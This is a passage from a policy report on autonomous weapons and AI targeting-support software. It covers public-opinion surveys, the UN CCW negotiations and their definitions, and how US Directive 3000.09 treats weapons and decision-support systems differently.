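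Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, criticised the film in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He agreed that small armed drones were feasible, but thought it far-fetched that governments would mass-produce them to kill civilians, that nobody would find a defence, and that terrorists could then obtain and launch them in large numbers. Russell and several colleagues replied in the same magazine. They argued mainly that a weapon that needs no human supervision can kill on any scale its owner can afford, because extra drones do not require extra operators.

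This dispute was about how bad autonomous weapons could get. The film also contains a decision-support problem, which neither its title nor its publicity highlighted. Before the drones can attack the students, someone has to use social media to identify them. In the targeting cycle, this step is called target development, and it would be just as alarming if a human pilot flew the drones.

### Whether films and labels change minds

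Journalists had been using film imagery for some time by then. *The Skynet Factor*, published on the political science site Good Authority, describes coverage of the first UN experts' meeting in May 2014. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" above a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. ICDS (2018), an Estonian security think tank, quotes Scharre as being "continually struck" by how much the *Terminator* films influenced the debate.

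The films and the campaign's name may not have made the public hostile to autonomous weapons. Carpenter tested the name in May 2013, a few weeks after the campaign's launch, in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. Half read questions about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". As she reported on Duck of Minerva, the wording made almost no difference. A majority opposed the weapons in either case, and nearly 40 per cent were strongly opposed. The label did not affect support for a campaign to ban them either. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

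Kevin Young and Carpenter followed this up with a paper in International Studies Quarterly, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television series they had seen from a list of popular titles. Half answered before the questions on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be on their minds, and half afterwards. Neither this priming nor the label "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first.

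The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because Young and Carpenter could not randomly assign how much science fiction people had consumed over their lives. Fans may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with films. The experiments also cannot detect an influence that everyone has already absorbed. By 2013 most Americans knew roughly what the Terminator was, so one more reminder would have had little to add. Still, the experiments are evidence against the idea that the slogan frightened people into opposition. In a comment under her 2013 post, Carpenter wrote that, based on her conversations with campaigners, the label had always been more about attracting the media, "which seems to have worked".

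For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022–23. They found that stories familiar from English-language films circulated in all four countries, alongside distinct local ones, particularly in India and Japan. Respondents leaned towards a negative view of weaponised AI and mostly wanted regulation, but they were uncertain and knew little about actual developments. Bode and colleagues did not try to establish whether the stories caused these attitudes.

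Military context affects public opinion more clearly than the label does. In an experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Americans were more favourable to autonomous weapons when the question presented the weapons as more necessary. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that every scenario Horowitz added to the baseline favoured the weapons, and that a fair test would also have included weapons that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that he had set out to learn how politicians' likely framing would affect opinion. The two largely agreed that most people oppose autonomous weapons when asked without further context, and that some change their minds when given a reason to want them.

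Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf gave 999 Americans one of five versions of a story about a UN-mandated counterinsurgency operation. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"*, opinion quickly turned in favour of the autonomous weapon when it was less likely than a human-operated one to misidentify its target. Reminders about command responsibility or human dignity had little effect. *Mind over Metal*, a 2026 article by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended the work to Brazil, Germany and China. Their institute's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, reports that information about the risk of error moved opinion in similar ways in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. These results cast doubt on Rosert and Sauer's advice that the campaign should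 rely on dignity, at least as a way of persuading the public.

### What the campaign's polls asked

The figures that campaigners cite most often come from polls by the market research company Ipsos for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In January 2017, 56 per cent of respondents opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 24 per cent did not. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) put opposition at 61 per cent. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), based on 20,505 adults in 28 countries, again found 61 per cent opposed, with 21 per cent in favour and the rest undecided. For the same poll, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports 62 per cent opposed among nearly 19,000 people.

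Opposition in the latest of these polls was highest in Sweden, at 76 per cent. India was the only country with a majority in favour, at 56 per cent. Among opponents, 66 per cent said machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 per cent worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent worried about technical failures. In ten of the 28 countries, including China, India, Russia and Israel, the samples were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports that almost three in four respondents in ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a treaty.

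The sponsor had an interest in the results, but Carpenter's independent survey pointed the same way. The sponsored survey was limited by its question, which described weapons that would select and attack targets "without human intervention" and distinguished them from current drones, for which humans select and attack targets. That was a fair description of the campaign's subject in those years, but it covered only weapons for which either a machine or a human decides. Respondents could not say what they thought of a human approving targets that software had found.

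### Nine countries in 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on an online Ipsos survey, carried out between late January and early March 2026, of 9,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses were lethal and three were not, and each group ranged from analysis by AI to action by AI alone. The table gives average ratings for one non-lethal use and all three lethal ones in eight of the countries.

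| Country | Find supply routes in satellite images | Identify targets for future air strikes | Suggest attack options during combat | Destroy enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
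| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |

People in every country, including China, liked the fully autonomous system least, and ratings usually dropped most at the point where the human was removed. They rated software that identifies targets for air strikes 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than that system, and found it almost as acceptable as using AI to look for supply routes in satellite images.

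The gap is real but modest, and even the autonomous system scored above 4, the middle of the scale, everywhere except the United Kingdom. This is hard to reconcile with the 61 per cent opposition in the earlier polls. One reason may be that Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system, which sounds less threatening than a weapon that seeks out people to attack. The war in Ukraine may also have changed opinions, and rating how appropriate something is differs from supporting or opposing it. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

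Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether machines should ever make decisions about life and death without human control. Respondents in all eight countries were strongly against it. On a scale where 7 meant the strongest agreement that this should never happen, national averages ranged from 5.71 in Taiwan to 6.17 in Germany. Yet people who held this and related principles more firmly were no less supportive of military AI overall. The standardised association between the principles and support was -0.02 across all six uses and -0.17 for the fully autonomous system alone. A value of -1 would mean that a person one standard deviation higher on principle was one standard deviation lower on support. Believing that AI benefits society was a far better predictor of support, at 0.63 across the six uses. People who were more worried about AI's risks were slightly more supportive of its military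 use, perhaps because they feared what other countries would do with it.

Objection to killer robots is widespread, but it barely extends to software that recommends targets. This would make sense if people find military AI acceptable because a human makes the decision. It does not show that the campaign taught them this view, since Carpenter found much the same unease about removing humans in May 2013, when the campaign had had little time to influence public opinion.

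Jungherr and colleagues classify suggesting attack options as a "human-in-the-loop" use, but their survey question did not specify that a human would approve anything, so the results reveal less about human approval than the label implies. Respondents had to assume that someone would weigh the suggestions, and they could imagine a careful officer with plenty of time. The survey did not ask about an officer with eighty entries to clear before the evening. Many respondents also felt unable to judge. In France, 294 of the 1,000 respondents gave no rating for the use of AI to identify air-strike targets, and in the United States 211 gave none. An experiment that varied how long the officer had for each target would show whether public support depends on a real check or just on the presence of a person.

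### Why a lone machine is the easier story

Autonomous weapons are easier to report on than decision-support systems. If a munition attacks a grain store by itself, a reporter can identify what was at fault and when, and has something to photograph. When an officer wrongly approves a target from a computer-generated list, the mistake happens in an office, perhaps a day before anyone dies, and several people share responsibility. The reporter would have to explain what the list was, how the target was scored and why the officer believed the score, and armed forces rarely release that information. Bode and colleagues describe narratives about AI as a way of simplifying something complex into plots, characters and settings, and the killer robot already serves as a character in such narratives.

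The evidence supports parts of this explanation. News organisations illustrated UN meetings with film robots, and the killer robots frame became more common in years when campaigners and scientists staged events for the press. The rest is plausible but untested. No one seems to have asked editors why they ran one story and turned down another, or compared how readers respond to the two kinds of error.

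A brief passage in a UN report about Kargu-2 drones in Libya made headlines around the world in 2021, although it did not establish that a drone had killed anyone on its own. Decision-support software also became major news in 2026, because of the part Anthropic's Claude played in American targeting in Iran. Humans were still approving the strikes, but this time reporters could write about a product that many of their readers used and a public quarrel between its maker and the Pentagon.

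## The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva had less freedom than journalists to take up targeting software, because the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus what their experts may discuss. Since 2014 they have limited these talks to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". After twelve years of meetings, they have agreed on a definition of such systems but not on a treaty, and the definition leaves out most software that recommends targets to people.

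### How the mandate fixed the subject

The CCW is a framework convention with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A proposal about a new weapon fits this structure easily, but one about software for intelligence staff would have been an awkward fit, whatever campaigners had asked for.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the process from informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that was open to all member states and could agree on recommendations. The subject of the talks stayed the same, and the mandate in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) still uses the phrase "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems".

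Diplomats could have read that phrase broadly enough to cover software that picks out targets, which is an emerging technology with an obvious connection to autonomous weapons. In practice, as Blanchard and Bruun explain, the mandate restricted the group to systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The group also stayed mostly neutral about technology and did not treat AI as essential to an autonomous weapon, because the talks grew out of worries about drones and targeted killing. The 2013 UN report that spurred them seldom mentions AI. Decision-support systems and the newer autonomous weapons both use AI, but the talks were about removing humans from targeting.

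In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Blanchard and Bruun also apply this principle to decision-support systems. Another principle covers the legal review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", a phrase broad enough to include some software. But the principles were written for lethal autonomous weapons systems, and no one had to apply them to anything else.

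In November 2023, the states gave the group a more ambitious task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant drafting the possible contents of a treaty without agreeing that there would be one. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. The group met formally for 30 days over three years.

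### A target-recommending system under the definition

In July 2024 the rolling text described a weapon system that "after activation, can select and engage a target", according to an annotated copy from Article 36 (2024). By 18 December 2025 the wording was longer. The table applies that version, from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), to the software that placed the grain store ninth on a list of eighty. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

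| Part of the definition | The grain-store software | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | It produces a list and has no weapon attached | Only if someone links it to a weapon |
| It "can identify, select, and engage a target" | It identifies the building and arguably selects it, but a pilot attacks | Partly |
| It does so "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | An officer approves the entry | No |
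| A system still counts if a human sets the target parameters | Staff may have set the parameters, but the system has already failed the main test | Makes no difference |
| A system still counts if it only damages objects or injures people | A building would be a relevant target | Makes no difference |
| States may later modify the definition or exclude types of system | They could in principle bring the software in | Not at present |

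The software clearly falls outside the definition. One good reason, in a convention on weapons, is that it has no weapon. The officer's approval is a weaker reason, because the definition does not specify how much a person must do to count as intervening. An officer who approves an entry in ten seconds has intervened, and so has one who spends an hour on it and requests a new image. Blanchard and Bruun would call the first arrangement a de facto autonomous weapon, but it does not clearly meet the definition.

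Most of the recorded arguments about scope concerned which weapons to include or exclude. *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks, describes one such argument, in which some feared that the chair's decision to restore the word "identify" would narrow the definition. Targeting software helps explain why. If one system identifies a target and passes it to a munition that selects and engages it, the munition's maker could argue that the munition performs only two of the three tasks and so falls outside the definition. The chair added the sentence on target parameters to ease such concerns. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the definition, by then paragraph 25 of the draft report, and not to narrow it.

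Before the group adopted the report in September, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of paragraph 25. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the test was what a system "is capable of", not its primary function or the purpose it was designed for, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose or function. On this reading, targeting software connected to a weapon could count as an autonomous weapon if the combination can attack alone, even while an officer is approving each shot. The Patriot in manual mode would count for the same reason. This reading is broader than the campaign's early definition and includes the experimental systems closest to the boundary.

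In his second clarification, by contrast, the chair distinguished between a category of targets, within which the weapon itself selects what to attack, and a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined". A weapon that selects targets within a category still meets the definition. The distinction implies that a weapon sent against a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation, may not.

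Suppose software recommends attacking a convoy, an officer approves within seconds, and a swarm of munitions then divides the vehicles among its members. The software falls outside the definition because it is not a weapon. The munitions may also fall outside it, because a person determined the group of targets. That depends largely on whether accepting a recommendation counts as "determining" the targets, which the chair did not address. If a quick approval is enough, targeting software could help exempt an autonomous weapon from the rules written for it.

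### Provisions that reach the software indirectly

Several measures in the December 2025 text would suit decision-support systems well. Under the text, states should do as much as possible to prevent automation bias and unintended bias in data. They should provide interfaces that users can understand, train people in the system's limits, and make sure that a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. They should also conduct legal reviews, including after significant modifications.

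Nearly all of these measures apply only to autonomous weapons, so they would cover targeting software only when someone uses it to help direct such a weapon. If an officer used the grain-store list to decide where to release a loitering munition, a serious effort to prevent automation bias would have to cover the list. The measures would not apply if the officer used the list to send a pilot, even though the out-of-date intelligence report would put the families in the building at the same risk.

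One paragraph has no such limit and confirms that international humanitarian law governs all weapons, means and methods of warfare, whatever technology they use. It therefore covers attacks that rely on a computer's recommendation, but it only restates law that already applied.

Legal reviews are the most promising indirect way to regulate decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun report the ICRC's view that decision-support software built into a weapon platform is a "means" of warfare, and that software which influences how forces use weapons is a "method". Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to review both, so if states accepted this interpretation, they would have to review much of the software without a new treaty. States have not systematically addressed the question, and the reviews in the rolling text are for autonomous weapons.

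### The September report

The group adopted its report by consensus at the end of its last session, with nearly 130 countries agreeing to the text. The official date is Friday 4 September 2026, although Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, puts the agreement on Saturday. The chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

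Three weeks later The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of important safeguards. These included a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). According to a more detailed summary of the Post's article by 谭 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, officials from the two countries made the changes on the final day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The changes also removed requirements that systems behave predictably and reliably, and that users consider ethics. The Post relied on documents and on three people with knowledge of the talks.

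The requirement was probably the closest the Geneva talks came to a rule on decision-support systems, because human review of machine-selected targets is the central issue with them. It would have had limited direct effect on other systems, since the text covered autonomous weapons, but it would have been a useful precedent. Campaigners could have asked why a person must check a target before a machine attacks it but not before a pilot does. The requirement's removal suggests that adding decision support to the talks would have met strong resistance, and that the name "killer robots" was not the main obstacle.

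Delegates responded the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations, but still wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiations. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide its own forms of human control. The United Kingdom called the outcome a milestone and asked for a new mandate with broad support. China supported further development of rules, provided that states agreed on the next step by consensus.

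Türkiye had already entered reservations on the evening of the adoption. It did not accept that the references to human judgement and control created a new legal standard or required constant human control over a weapon. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. These reservations matter for any attempt to extend the text to software, because a state that thinks "human judgement" only restates existing law will not read it as setting how long an officer must spend on each target.

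Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Support for negotiations had been rising. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70 a year later.

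### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, could have turned the experts' work into treaty negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, draws on reporting by Politico and NPR to describe how Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates therefore continued in informal sessions. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

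Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. JURIST reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. A majority was not enough, however, because the talks required consensus.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 changed over the week. A clear majority supported the proposal at first, and a dozen states wanted the negotiations finished in one year. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon someone suggested a "framework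 protocol", but nobody seemed able to explain what the term meant.

At about two on Saturday morning, the draft on the screen included the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether to make it legally binding.

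Changing the verb from "negotiate" to "elaborate" was a substantial concession to opponents of binding rules. Under a mandate to elaborate an instrument, states can spend two years drafting and then choose voluntary guidelines. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed them to working towards binding rules, although any state could still have held up the result.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules, as had Russia and the United States. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria made concessions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, according to a Brazilian diplomat.

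Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome "an empty agreement". Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots warned that armed forces were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". Her remark reflects the campaign's aims, which are wider than the new mandate. The mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons systems, so decision-support systems will stay largely outside the convention's work until at least the end of 2028.

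In its statement on the September 2025 session, the campaign had already referred to AI-powered decision support in Gaza while asking for a treaty on autonomous weapons (Sharing4Good, *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*). The final expert session in 2026 included a side event on "Military AI Beyond Weapons", according to the programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Side events let campaigners and researchers raise subjects that are not on the agenda, but they do not lead to decisions. The chair's account of the disputes over paragraph 25 mentions proposals to define the weapons by purpose or primary function, but none to add targeting software.

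### Forums with a wider scope

Governments have discussed other military uses of AI elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. None of these imposes legal obligations.

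| Forum or text | Support | Bearing on decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Recognised that AI can shape decisions and that humans must stay responsible for them |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Asked for appropriate human involvement in military AI generally |
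| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China | General principles on responsibility, testing and training |
| US Political Declaration, November 2023 | More than 50 states, without China or Russia | Applies to military AI in general and asks for training against automation bias |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | A large majority, with Russia and North Korea against | Affirmed that international law applies and sought views on military AI other than autonomous weapons |

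These texts are broad enough to cover the officer with eighty entries, but they offer little practical help. The Political Declaration is the most practical because it includes a specific measure that an army can adopt, training people to resist automation bias. But training does not give an officer more time or an independent source of information. Support for the REAIM texts has also shrunk, and the two countries with the most advanced AI stayed out in 2026.

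Autonomous weapons also featured heavily in these forums. Blanchard and Bruun count the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and REAIM as two further tracks where they have been discussed since 2023. They call autonomous weapons a "clear, prominent and dramatic example" of military AI, which helps explain why forums with a much wider remit gave them so much attention.

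Resolution 79/239 was an exception because it asked the Secretary-General to collect views particularly on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems, which the Assembly was handling in separate resolutions. This led to the Secretary-General's 2025 report and many of the submissions that now call for rules on targeting software. In 2025 the Assembly followed up by arranging informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. The division of labour therefore helped scrutiny of decision-support systems in one respect, by giving states a forum where autonomous weapons would not take up the time. But that forum came a decade after the first CCW meeting, and informal exchanges cannot set rules.

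The ICRC has likewise sought weaker measures for decision-support systems than for autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has asked states for binding rules on autonomous weapons, including bans on unpredictable ones and on those that target people. For decision-support systems it has only made recommendations, such as conducting legal reviews and preserving human judgement in decisions on the use of force. The ICRC has considerable authority on the law of war, but its recommendations do not bind states. A softer approach to decision-support systems is partly justified, because the same program can endanger civilians or help to find them, depending on how people use it. This makes a ban harder to draft, but rules on verification, time and record-keeping are just as necessary.

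### Where rules on decision support could come from

In June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for states, and judged that the similarities and differences between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems could justify any of them. Events in 2026 have changed the relative strength of the arguments for these options.

States could add decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. This would let them draw on diplomats' expertise in human control, accountability and the behaviour of people who supervise machines, without paying for another process. Blanchard and Bruun see two drawbacks. A forum that is neutral about technology might neglect problems specific to AI and lose touch with what regulators have learned in health care and policing. The software also varies so widely that diplomats would have to either concentrate on the few systems most like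 weapons or cover so many uses that they said little about any of them.

The consensus rule is now a stronger objection to widening the agenda. If Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" for weapons that attack by themselves, it is unlikely to accept a broader subject. A wider agenda would also give opponents of a treaty more to argue about. More realistically, the expert group could use its 2027 and 2028 sessions to clarify whether nominal approval counts as human intervention, and whether an officer who accepts a computer's suggestion has "determined" a group of targets. Both questions fall within the mandate because they concern the definition of an autonomous weapon.

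The second option is a new process dedicated to decision support. It could sit within the General Assembly, REAIM or even the CCW, as a separate working group. It would let specialists deal with data collection, surveillance and human rights, which the talks on autonomous weapons have largely left aside. Blanchard and Bruun warn that agreeing on its scope and building expertise would take time and resources, and that two processes could produce contradictory rules for overlapping systems. The convoy example shows that they could also leave a gap, if participants in each assumed that the other was covering the attack.

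States could also rely on general principles for military AI instead of addressing the software specifically, which is more or less what they do now. This keeps the discussion flexible and avoids arguments about how to classify a system. As Blanchard and Bruun point out, though, the results are likely to be general and to lack detailed measures against particular risks. The existing texts support this point, since an army could endorse all of them and still give its officers a few seconds for each target.

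A dedicated process in the General Assembly looks like the best of these choices. The Assembly votes by majority, so neither Russia nor the United States could by itself keep the subject off the agenda or remove a requirement for human review. The Assembly has also already treated military AI in general separately from autonomous weapons. The serious drawback is that its resolutions are not binding, so the armed forces that use targeting software most could ignore them. But those forces could just as easily stay out of a treaty, and agreed standards would at least give legislators, courts and military lawyers something to measure national practice against.

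## Pentagon Directive 3000.09 and legal reviews of weapons

The United States had rules on autonomous weapons before the Geneva talks began. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Pentagon replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. Both versions set out which officials must approve such weapons and which tests and legal checks come first. Neither bans autonomous weapons or requires a human to approve every attack. Software that recommends targets to an officer is outside the directive unless it forms part of a weapon system.

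The original directive is dated 21 November 2012, within days of the publication of *Losing Humanity* and five months before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it, according to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Officials could hardly have written a department-wide policy in response to a report published the same week, so the campaign cannot have produced the Pentagon's threshold. Sharkey and other academics had been warning about such weapons for years, however, and may have influenced the drafters. The Geneva group may also have drawn on the Pentagon's wording. Its 2024 draft was almost identical to the 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), of a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention.

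### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. In den Bosch made much the same distinction in Geneva in September 2026.

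Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may identify targets, alert the operator to them and time the shot, as long as the operator controls the choice of target. Decision-support systems perform some of the same functions, but the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore covers a recommendation from a weapon's own computer but not one from a separate program at headquarters. Humans choose the targets in both cases, so the presence of a human does not explain the exclusion. The directive also excludes mines, cyber tools and unarmed platforms.

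Most autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. These officials check that:

- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
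- the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area;
- the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or setting change substantially. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the standard of human judgement has lacked a clear definition.

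Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, an exemption that would usually cover the Patriot in auto-fire mode. The review also doesn't apply to weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it for any other weapon if there is an urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report these waivers, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, and the provision reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory gives it 30 days.

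Exempt weapons must still pass realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and developers must test them again after changes. They also need a legal review and an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

The 2023 revision mostly clarified procedures. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) considered it an inadequate response to the risks.

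Outsiders cannot tell how much the senior review has constrained anyone. Human Rights Watch pointed out that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems.

### Two systems, two sets of approvals

Suppose the Pentagon wants to buy both systems from the grain-store case: the loitering munition that looks for depots and the software that ranks the same building for an officer. None of the directive's exemptions covers the munition, because it selects its own targets and is not used for defense.

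| Stage | Loitering munition | Target-nominating software |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Three senior officials approve it after a preliminary legal review | No approval under the directive |
| Testing | Realistic operational tests, repeated after changes | Only whatever general acquisition and AI rules require |
| Before fielding | Three senior officials approve it after a full legal review | No approval under the directive |
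| Each attack | A commander authorises the launch, and the munition selects the target | An officer approves the target, normally with advice from planners and lawyers |

If the officer chose the grain store from the software's list and sent the munition there, the munition would count as semi-autonomous. It would not need senior review, but it would still need testing and a legal review. The directive would not require testing or a legal review for the software, even though the officer relied on it to choose the target. If engineers linked the software to the munition so that a high score launched an attack, the combination would probably count as a new autonomous weapon and need senior approval.

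The software's recommendations still have to go through the normal targeting process. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) described a 230-page manual on identifying and approving targets, which warned that careless target development could do strategic damage. Rules of engagement limit what forces may attack, whether a person or software proposed the target. Planners estimate the likely civilian harm, higher commanders decide on the riskier strikes, and military lawyers advise on whether an attack is lawful.

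Some general rules also apply to the software as a product. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the defense secretary adopted in 2020, call for all its AI to have well-defined uses and be tested for them. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. But the department has few people to enforce such rules. By February 2026, the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

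The Asser Institute's description of decision-support systems as "largely unregulated" is therefore too strong for the United States. Their output may get more checks than an autonomous weapon's choices, because staff are supposed to examine every target, while reviewers approve each type of munition only once. But staff examine the targets rather than the software, and nobody has to show three senior officials how often the software's top entries are wrong. A lawyer who sees only the software's evidence also cannot correct for what is missing. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already uses the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled targeting software.

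Targeting doctrine may be getting weaker as a control. According to SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, the Pentagon approved new doctrine in April 2026 under which commanders supervise AI-initiated strikes and may have only seconds to veto them. The doctrine is not public, so this second-hand account needs caution. If it is accurate, the arrangement matches level 4 on Sharkey's scale, which he considered unacceptable. It would also arguably make the software and the weapon together an autonomous weapon under the directive.

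### A proposal to cover decision support

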